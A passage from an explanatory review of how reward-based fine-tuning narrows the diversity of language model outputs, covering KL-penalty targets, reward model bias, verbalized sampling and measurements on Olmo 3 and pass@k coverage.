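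When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, a particular value of β makes the two sequences equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

In the route example, the switch is at β = 0.2/log 2, or about 0.29. Above this value Bridge Street is more likely, and below it Mill Lane is. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 possible tokens. Two groups of good tokens had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so the predicted switch was at β = 0.132. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

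The formula also works for groups of sequences that share a reward, and narrowing in practice is most likely to appear at the level of these groups. A policy that always writes one exact 100-word text may have to move hundreds of nats from the reference model, which is more than training usually allows. A policy that always writes in a style the reference model uses 10% of the time needs to move only log 10, or 2.3 nats. Its texts could all differ in wording but share that style.

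### What this implies for learned reward models

The formula suggests that small scoring errors can decide which kind of output remains after training, though GX-Chen and colleagues did not test this directly. Suppose people like bulleted and unbulleted answers equally, but a reward model scores the bulleted ones 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap predicts that people will choose the bulleted answer only 52.5% of the time. If the reference model used both styles equally often, the same gap at β = 0.005, the value in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, would make bulleted answers 490 million times as likely as unbulleted ones in the target distribution.

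Real reward models have errors of this kind. Fein and colleagues found that they respond to length and expressions of doubt. Averaging several reward models would reduce independent errors but not any bias they share. A gap of 0.01 would still produce a ratio of 7:1 at this β.

A verifier can remove a kind of output by rejecting it, even though it does not create small random differences in reward between correct answers. If a strict checker gives a reward of 1 to "1/2" but 0 to "0.5", the target distribution contains almost none of the second form.

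### Why nonzero probability is a weak guarantee

Some researchers argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formalizes the argument. If the reference model assigns every output a positive probability, then so does the target distribution, because exp(r/β) is always positive. The paper concludes that the generator cannot collapse to a few outputs.

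The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be far too small to matter. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse sequence has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, so in practice it would never appear in a sample. The paper itself notes that the target concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weight approaches zero.

The property also doesn't distinguish a collapsed network from a varied one. A language model normally computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which makes every token's probability positive, so even a policy trained with no KL penalty would have the property. A more useful test is to count how many samples it takes to see each kind of good output.

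*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite: maximizing average reward causes the collapse, and a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. This is consistent with the route table, where the result depends entirely on β.

GX-Chen and colleagues also analyze an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness directly. With a bonus of weight η added to the KL penalty, the target becomes proportional to

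π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

This does change the ratio between equally good answers. If η equals β, a 9:1 ratio becomes 3:1. The bonus also evens out the reference probabilities of bad answers, which makes rare nonsense more likely relative to common nonsense.

### The dispute over reverse KL

Another explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods such as GRPO minimize reverse KL, which favors concentrating on a single solution. Minimizing forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), would favor covering all solutions, but it requires samples from the target distribution π*, which are hard to obtain.

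The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks. The best curve under the reverse divergence sits on one peak, because that divergence heavily penalizes probability in the gap between them. The forward divergence instead heavily penalizes missing a peak, so its best curve stretches over both.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens only because a single bell curve cannot match two peaks. If the model is flexible enough to match the target, minimizing the divergence in either direction brings it to zero and gives the same result. If the target itself has only one peak, neither direction will restore the others, so they attribute the narrowing to the target.

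Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is a separate change, and it does not turn training into forward KL matching. It produces a different target:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good answers again keep their reference ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on whether the KL penalty is forward or reverse. Their formulas suggest that this choice can matter a great deal when rewards are unequal. For two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and β = 0.001, the forward penalty gives target probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%, a ratio of 200:1, while the reverse penalty gives a ratio of 10^43:1. Both targets are narrow, but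 a few hundred samples from the forward target would usually include the second output.

### What correct-or-incorrect rewards should preserve

With a verifier and no penalty, every policy that is always correct has the same average reward of 1. One that repeats a single correct answer scores as well as one that produces thousands. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the KL penalty breaks this tie in favor of variety. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct outputs:

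p(y) = π_ref(y)/A if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

A developer could sample from the filtered model without training by generating outputs from the reference model and discarding the incorrect ones. Among all policies that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence. The divergence is log(1/A), where A is the reference model's success rate, so a success rate of 10% gives 2.3 nats.

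The target also has a simple success rate μ for each β:

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)

For the target to succeed 90% of the time, β needs to be 0.45 if the reference model succeeds half the time, and 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time. Even if the reference model succeeds only once in a million samples, a β of 0.06 is small enough. With a reference success rate of 10% and β = 0.1, the target is already correct 99.96% of the time. Lowering β to 0.001 would barely change this target, but it could make the target extremely narrow if the reward were learned.

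### When the network cannot represent the target

The filtered model may be beyond the network's reach. Dymetman argues that a small β then pushes training toward a few outputs. He illustrates this with five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. He compares four policies:

| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Share correct | KL from the reference (nats) |
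|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Broad policy | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.44 |
| Narrow policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 |
| Single output | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

The broad policy would have to move 7% of its probability to match the filtered model, while the narrow policy would have to move 54%. But the narrow policy is correct 5 percentage points more often. Its KL divergence is 0.78 nats higher, so it has the higher objective whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

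If the network can represent every policy in the table except the filtered model, the same calculation gives the best policy at each β. The broad policy is best when β is above 0.064, and the narrow policy is best between 0.064 and about 0.019. Below that, the policy with a single output is best, because its tiny gain in correctness outweighs the loss of variety.

Dymetman expects real language models to face this problem because memorizing one correct output is easier than matching the filtered model, which requires coordinated changes at every point where correct outputs diverge. He presents this as a qualitative prediction and tests it on a very small generator.

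The generator writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The reference model chooses the last token using both earlier ones, and is correct about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the last token using only the middle one, so it cannot remember what the first token was. These are the sequences that dominate after training:

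| β | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six correct sequences that this policy drops. Dymetman found policies of the same restricted type that were much closer to the filtered model, but the one that minimized the forward KL divergence was correct only 39% of the time, so it kept its variety largely by continuing to produce incorrect sequences. He favors other divergences that aim directly at the filtered model, such as those used in α-DPG, a training method he helped develop.

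His result supports part of the case against reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the direction of the divergence makes no difference if the network can match its target, but it can make a large difference otherwise. It is still unclear how closely a large language model can approximate its own filtered version on real tasks.

### Narrowing on the way to the target

The restricted policy's limits account for the fall from nine correct sequences to three, but the fall from three to one came from the training procedure, which had not reached the best policy available. To always be correct, the restricted policy must follow each middle token with a fixed last token, so it can produce at most three different sequences. It can produce those three in any proportions, and the KL penalty is lower for all three in their reference proportions than for any one of them alone.

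Dymetman found a similar failure in a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. With a small β, gradient ascent quickly moved the policy toward a few correct sequences, and it stayed near them. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, which suggests lowering β gradually.

A simple calculation shows how optimizing a reward can narrow the outputs. Suppose a policy gives a common correct answer a probability of 45%, a rare correct answer 5% and a wrong answer 50%, and a softmax computes these probabilities from a separate adjustable score for each answer. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times its advantage. Both correct answers have the same advantage, so the common one's score initially rises nine times as fast. Without a KL penalty, the ratio of their probabilities grows from 9:1 to about 80:1 by the time the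 policy is 99% correct. A penalty would eventually bring the ratio back to 9:1, but a weak one acts slowly, and training may stop first.

GX-Chen and colleagues observed collapse in an experiment with equal rewards. They asked a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose 1 or 2 at random, and gave either answer a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving only one answer. In most of these runs that answer was 1, which the original model already favored.

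If the reference model strongly favored 1, the target may explain many of these runs. It cannot explain a run that ended on 2, because equal rewards never reverse the reference model's preference. A plausible cause of such a run is random variation in the early samples, which can put either answer ahead, and training then widens the lead. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely in the target.

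### Annotators' preference for typical text

The reward data can narrow the outputs even if the reward model fits that data perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators favor familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Here r_true is real quality, log π_ref measures how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the target gives

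π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes common outputs more common. Two equally good answers no longer keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a 9:1 ratio becomes 81:1. When many answers are about equally good, as with jokes or stories, their relative probabilities depend mainly on how typical they are.

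Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They checked whether people rated the more probable response as more helpful, using two large pretrained models to measure probability. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

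This is good evidence that annotators rate more typical responses higher, but weaker evidence that they do so out of bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organization, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect real quality.

The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula for the target uses the total for the sequence. For a response of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. If the ratings and the reward have the same scale, a 9:1 ratio would become about 10:1 at β = 0.1 and 110:1 at β = 0.005. So the bias probably matters little under a strong KL penalty and a great deal under a weak one.

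Collecting more preferences of the same kind would not prevent this narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences would include their taste for conventional responses. A verifier does not favor conventional responses, so annotators' taste cannot explain a loss of variety when correctness is the only reward.

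Optimizing a reward does not explain all the narrowing in chat models. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems, defined as 100% minus the average similarity between them, at each training stage of Tulu-3, a family of open language models. Diversity fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the fall came before any training on preference pairs.

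### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues increase variety by changing the prompt rather than the model's weights. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for five possible responses, each with a numerical probability, and tells it to sample at random from the full distribution. Asking only for responses with a probability below 0.10 increases variety further.

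The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request. The typical response to "Tell me a joke about cars" is one well-known joke, and in one test a model gave the same joke about a fork in the road all five times. A typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities has to contain several different jokes.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a list could reproduce the pretrained model's distribution exactly. The proof assumes that the model can state the right probabilities, so it shows only that the method can work in principle. In one encouraging test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of pretraining text.

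In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the measured diversity of direct requests. It kept the diversity of Tulu-3's poems at about 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for direct requests. The model could therefore still produce much of the variety that direct requests no longer elicited.

Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

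| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on factual questions with many valid answers. It compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 84.3% of the valid ones when the prompt asked for probabilities and 89.8% when it did not. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 89.8% and 88.6%. A plain request for many answers is therefore sensible to try first.

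Both kinds of request work only with a model that follows written instructions. Generators of vehicle routes or molecules usually can't follow them, so restoring any variety they lose requires changing their training or sampling settings.

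## When diversity falls, holds or rises: the measurements

Fine-tuning on a reward usually makes a language model's answers to any one prompt more alike, but measured losses range from a few percent to most of the original diversity. Part of this range comes from differences between diversity measures, which can move in opposite directions on the same model. The rest depends on the type of reward, the model's earlier training, the length of the run, the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference model, and the task. Researchers have varied run length and penalty strength while holding other settings fixed, but most of the evidence on the other factors compares models or tasks that differ in several ways at once.

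### Measures of variety

Per-prompt diversity is how much several outputs for the same prompt differ, averaged over many prompts. Cross-prompt diversity is how much outputs for different prompts differ, using one output per prompt. A summarizer that always writes the same summary of a given article has no per-prompt diversity, but its cross-prompt diversity can still be high because the articles differ. If it also starts every summary with the same phrase, its cross-prompt diversity falls.

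Four scores for text are common:

- Word-level diversity counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of outputs. It divides this count by the number expected from random draws, so that long outputs have no automatic advantage.
- Meaning-level diversity uses a network that turns each text into a vector, with similar meanings close together. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of outputs.
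- Logical diversity uses a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. A score near 0 means that the outputs imply each other, 1 means that they are unrelated, and a higher score means that contradictions outweigh implications.
- The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct outputs. It is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between outputs, divided by the number of outputs.

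Suppose a model writes 16 stories, eight of them copies of one story and eight copies of an unrelated one. The Vendi score is 2, and the meaning-level score is 0.53 because 64 of the 120 pairs differ. If 15 are copies of the first story and one is different, the scores fall to 1.26 and 0.125.

For tasks with a verifier, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), so two correct answers among 256 samples give a pass@64 of 44%. At large k, the average pass@k over problems shows what fraction of them the model can solve at all. Pass@k does not measure variety among the solutions, since a model that writes the same correct proof every time has a pass@k of 100%.

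Diversity scores can also be computed on correct outputs only. Wrong answers usually differ from the right one and from each other, so training that raises accuracy tends to lower the scores over all outputs, even if the correct solutions stay as varied as before.

### When the measures disagree

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied all of these measures to 13 models of about 7 billion parameters each from Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. The table compares the pretrained model with the final version of Think, which reasons before it answers. The scores exclude the reasoning.

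| Measure | Stories, pretrained | Stories, Think | Algebra, pretrained | Algebra, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level diversity | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Meaning-level diversity | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Logical diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Effective number of outputs | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| pass@16 | – | – | 75.6% | 78.8% |

On stories, word-level diversity more than tripled while meaning-level diversity fell by 63%, so Think told more similar stories in more varied words. The pretrained model's word-level score may be low partly because of repetition within each story, which this measure penalizes. On algebra, the outputs became more alike by every text measure, but Think solved slightly more of the problems within 16 attempts.

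*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper, found a similar conflict. Supervised and reward-based training affected the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of complete outputs. A claim that training reduced diversity therefore needs to specify the measure. For most uses of text, the most relevant measure is a meaning-level score for each prompt. Pass@k is more relevant when a verifier can pick out the correct sample.

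### Learned reward models

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early and detailed comparison for learned reward models. They started from LLaMA, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to summarize online posts in three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a set of about 120,000 posts with summaries.
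2. Fitting a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries.
3. PPO against that reward model, with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.05.

They also tested instruction-following models that other researchers had trained in a very similar way. For each of 500 prompts, they drew 16 outputs and calculated word-level, meaning-level and logical diversity.

RL reduced per-prompt diversity substantially compared with the supervised model. Cross-prompt diversity fell less, and only on some measures. Quality rose, as judged by GPT-4, which preferred the RL model's outputs on both familiar prompts and unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for a model trained on online posts.

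This comparison starts from the supervised model, so it measures only the diversity lost in the step that uses the reward, not any lost earlier in supervised training. Kirk and colleagues used one penalty weight throughout, so their main results do not show how much diversity a stronger penalty would have preserved. Some narrowing was predictable from the target distribution. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally common outputs 7.4 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 1 makes it about 500 million times as likely.

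According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models keep more diversity when only high-quality outputs are counted. This more favorable result is compatible with the earlier one, because a model that writes 16 different stories, of which one is readable, offers less useful variety than a model that writes three distinct good ones.

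Image generators show a similar loss of diversity. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) reports that training with GRPO on a quality score for each image improves quality but produces increasingly similar images in its later stages. Its remedy raised semantic diversity by 13% to 18% over existing methods at equal quality. This figure doesn't measure how much diversity was originally lost, but it shows that ordinary training had lost diversity that could have been kept without lowering quality. The model forms an image by gradually removing noise, so the result may not apply exactly to generators that choose one token at a time.

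The evidence for molecules is weaker. Jaques and colleagues found that RL with a hand-written reward made the network favor simple molecules. They reported validity and drug-likeness but not the number of distinct molecules, so the result only suggests a loss of variety. For vehicle routes, TrajGPT-R's entropy across the city rose, though its choices from one road to the next became more predictable.

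### The state of the model before RL

Olmo 3 shows how much the loss attributed to RL can depend on earlier training. Its developers released checkpoints after each stage of three lines of training:

- Think received supervised training on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then RL.
- Instruct started from Think's supervised checkpoint and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. It then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same RL stage as Think.
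- RL-Zero applied RL directly to the pretrained model. It has six versions, with rewards for math, code, instruction following or a general mixture of tasks.

According to Karouzos and colleagues, the RL stages of Think and Instruct used verifiers and no KL penalty. The math, code and instruction-following versions of RL-Zero also used automatic checks, which for instruction following tested constraints on the form of the answer. These RL results are therefore not evidence about learned reward models. The DPO stages are more relevant because they train on preferences.

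The next table gives the change in meaning-level diversity at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity:

| Line | Supervised training | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised training caused most of the diversity loss in both longer lines. Think learned from only two teachers, and imitating a narrow set of examples narrows a model's outputs even without a reward. The 38% loss for Instruct is a net figure, because Instruct began from Think's checkpoint, which had already lost 62%. Instruct's broader training data restored some of that diversity, and DPO then removed much of that gain.

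The same RL stage increased diversity slightly in Think and reduced it slightly in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left before RL, so RL could only bring back some suppressed outputs, while Instruct still had diversity to remove. This is plausible, but each line is a single training run, and an average change of 4 or 5 points might not recur in another. The changes also vary widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, RL lowered Instruct's diversity by 37% of the pretrained model's level and Think's by almost nothing.

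RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that RL preserves variety than it appears. The pretrained model answered 56% of GSM8K problems correctly, the RL-Zero versions between 50% and 61%, and the final Think model 93%. RL changed the RL-Zero models' accuracy so little that one would also expect little change in the variety of their outputs. A fair test would compare variety after RL had brought both kinds of model to the same accuracy.

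Karouzos and colleagues also argue that a more specific reward causes a greater loss of diversity. The type of verifier may matter, but their models do not establish an order. The instruction-following version kept 99% of the original diversity and the code version 88%. But their task-by-task scores give about 95% for the math version and 87% for the general one, which kept the least despite having the least specific reward. The 99% also depends heavily on one task, predicting a program's output, on which diversity doubled. Without that task, the instruction-following version kept 93%.

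Another possible cause is the reasoning that Think generates before its answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the three Think checkpoints answer directly. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry, but diversity changed little on most tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, not in its output format.

The three summarization tasks are an exception to that conclusion. For the final Think model, meaning-level diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on online posts, from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles and from 0.09 to 0.17 on a second. The summaries also became much worse. On the first set of news articles, the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so much of the added diversity may consist of different mistakes.

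### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or because its correct outputs become more alike. Measuring diversity among only the correct outputs separates these causes. On GSM8K, the average meaning-level score for all outputs fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the pretrained model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct outputs, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the overall drop therefore remains when wrong answers are excluded, and the rest comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

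Karouzos and colleagues report these shares of genuine narrowing for six tasks with automatic checks:

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions | 83% |
| Three sets of math problems | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

The shares are rough because they depend on how one averages over models and problems. For example, the average scores for the final Think model alone give about 65% for MBPP instead of 38%. The correct-only score is also defined only for problems with at least two correct outputs. The pretrained model has fewer such problems than Think, so the two averages cover different sets of problems.

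Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of the same outputs. They broke each working program into small pieces of syntax and measured how many pieces two programs did not share. On MBPP, this distance fell from 0.93 in the pretrained model to 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. Think's working programs were more alike than the pretrained model's, but how much more depended on the set of problems.

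Tasks with one good answer sometimes lost more diversity than tasks with many. Think kept 37% of the original meaning-level diversity on stories, 30% on GSM8K, 62% on geometry and only 22% on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values. The type of task more clearly affects how much the loss matters than how large it is. A user with an arithmetic problem loses little if all 16 solutions use the same correct method, but a user who asks about a moral dispute may see only one of several reasonable positions.

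Diversity scores cannot show whether those positions are still there. On PRISM, Think's answers contradicted each other slightly more than they implied each other, with a logical score of 1.04, while Instruct's score was 0.95. Think may have kept several points of view, or it may be inconsistent. On stories, a judge model preferred Think's more uniform output to the pretrained model's in 97% of comparisons.

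Variety is useful even when a problem has only one answer, because repeated attempts help only if they differ. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised the pretrained model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, partly because Think's accuracy was already high. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of the algebra problems. The same method added 15 points for RL-Zero's math version and 7 for Think without its reasoning, whose correct answers were about half as varied as RL-Zero's.

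### How many problems the model can still solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RL with a verifier teaches language models to solve new problems. In math, programming and visual reasoning, the RL models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of math and science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the RL model within 128 attempts.

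RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score at large k. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25. The curves for programming followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are very unlikely there because programs have to pass a set of tests.

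Several changes to the training or sampling made little difference:

- Six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. In every case, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.
- Raising the number of samples per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one.
- Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes token choices more random, helped slightly. Even with the same entropy as the original model, the RL model solved fewer problems at large k.

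The last result shows that overconfident token choices, which a user could correct with a sampling setting, explain only part of the lost coverage.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of RL models remain bounded by those of the original model. There is strong evidence that coverage falls, but weaker evidence for a strict bound. The original model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems, with 16 solutions to each. Overall coverage could also fall even if RL made some new problems solvable, as long as it lost more. Fu and colleagues' progress rewards did make some new problems solvable, though with the help of reference solutions.

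Unlike RL, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions let a model solve more problems than the original at every k in Yue and colleagues' tests. Olmo 3's Think model also learned from stronger teachers. It solved more algebra problems, but its answers to any given problem became much more alike.

### Length of training

Yue and colleagues also followed one RL run over time. The average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in more detail in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model, on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes over the problems), with a verifier, eight samples per problem and no KL penalty.

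The table gives averages for two sets of harder problems that were not in the training data:

| | Before RL | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 26.5% | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| pass@256 | 79.7% | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first five epochs. The remaining 15 raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided about half of the drop in pass@256 with almost the same pass@1. The other half came while pass@1 was still improving, so overlong training does not explain the whole drop.

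Chen and colleagues start their explanation from the formula for pass@k. If p is the success rate on a problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, the slope is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and almost zero when p is one in eight. A problem with one success in eight samples therefore probably has a pass@256 close to 1 already. More training on it cannot raise pass@256 much, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions that the model already prefers.

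A problem's true success rate may differ greatly from the rate seen in eight samples, so Chen and colleagues average the slope over the success rates that are plausible given those samples. The average is 8.73 after no successes and 0.27 after one, so a problem with no successes has about 32 times as much room for improvement as a problem with one.

They then tested the idea by restricting which problems could change the model. Training only on problems with no successes in eight samples raised pass@256 above its original level on both sets of harder problems. Every sample from these unsolved training problems was wrong, so training only made the sampled mistakes less likely. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. This comparison is the best evidence that the choice of training problems causes some of the loss, because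 the model, the data source and the algorithm stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable later. Part of this movement is chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.2% would be solved at least once in 256 attempts 40% of the time, so it could appear to change between solvable and unsolvable even if the model stayed the same. The restricted training runs are better evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model solves.

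The experiments used one training set and one model size. Longer training does not always go with lower diversity, either. Two of Olmo 3's RL-Zero models are later versions that trained for more steps. On the eight tasks outside math, code and factual questions, the first code version kept 85% of the pretrained model's meaning-level diversity and the later one kept 94%. The two code versions may differ in more than the number of steps, so this comparison is weaker evidence than following a single run.

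### Strength of the anchor

Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with weight 0.001 to GRPO. The trained model's pass@1 hardly changed, but its pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This is surprising because the penalty should favor keeping all correct answers in their original proportions. The result shows that including a KL penalty does not guarantee coverage, but they tested only one very small weight, so it does not show what a strong penalty would do.

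Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found the expected effect when training favored one point of view. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable choices that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They then tested each copy on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training.

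The experiment tested supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. It also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RL with a learned reward model on Llama-3.1. For RL, the expected reward was calculated exactly from the probabilities of the two choices, so chance in sampling answers cannot explain the narrowing.

With all three methods, the models increasingly took the trained side when answering neutral questions. Under supervised training, they took it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. The training was meant to do this, but it also had the less expected effect of reducing steerability, the ability to take a particular side when the user asks for it. Dierking and colleagues counted a question as steerable only if the model followed instructions to take each of the two sides. Steerability started high and gradually fell, even on topics outside the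 training data.

Later checkpoints were harder to steer. After the same number of steps, models trained with a weaker KL penalty were also harder to steer than those trained with a stronger one, under both RL and DPO. Steering also became harder outside multiple-choice questions, but more slowly. Some models that no longer chose the opposing side from a list could still argue for it in their own words, until further training reduced that ability too.

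A model can fail to take the other side because it refuses to, or because it can no longer identify which answer belongs to that side. Dierking and colleagues tested recognition by describing one side and asking the model which answer expressed it. Recognition declined at about the same rate as steerability. When steering failed on a question, recognition usually failed too, and refusal accounted for only a small share of these failures.

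These experiments give stronger causal evidence than a comparison of released chat models, because the researchers changed the length of training and the weight of the penalty themselves. But the researchers deliberately trained toward one side on a narrow set of questions, while ordinary chat training combines many goals, so the effect in a commercial model could be much larger or smaller.

The loss was also partly reversible. Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama-3.1 models from supervised training, which had almost no steerability left, and briefly trained them to recognize which answer matched each side. Both recognition and steerability rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained preference on neutral ones. The recognition and steerability questions have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be simple transfer between them. Still, the quick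 recovery suggests that supervised training had made the opposing view hard to reach without erasing it.

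## Keeping diversity while raising the reward

A developer can protect diversity during fine-tuning by changing the reward, the divergence that training minimizes, or the samples and data the policy learns from. The methods also differ in their goals. If the reference model produces two correct answers in a 9:1 ratio, some methods are designed to preserve that ratio, while others are designed to make both answers equally common.

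### Equal probability for every acceptable output

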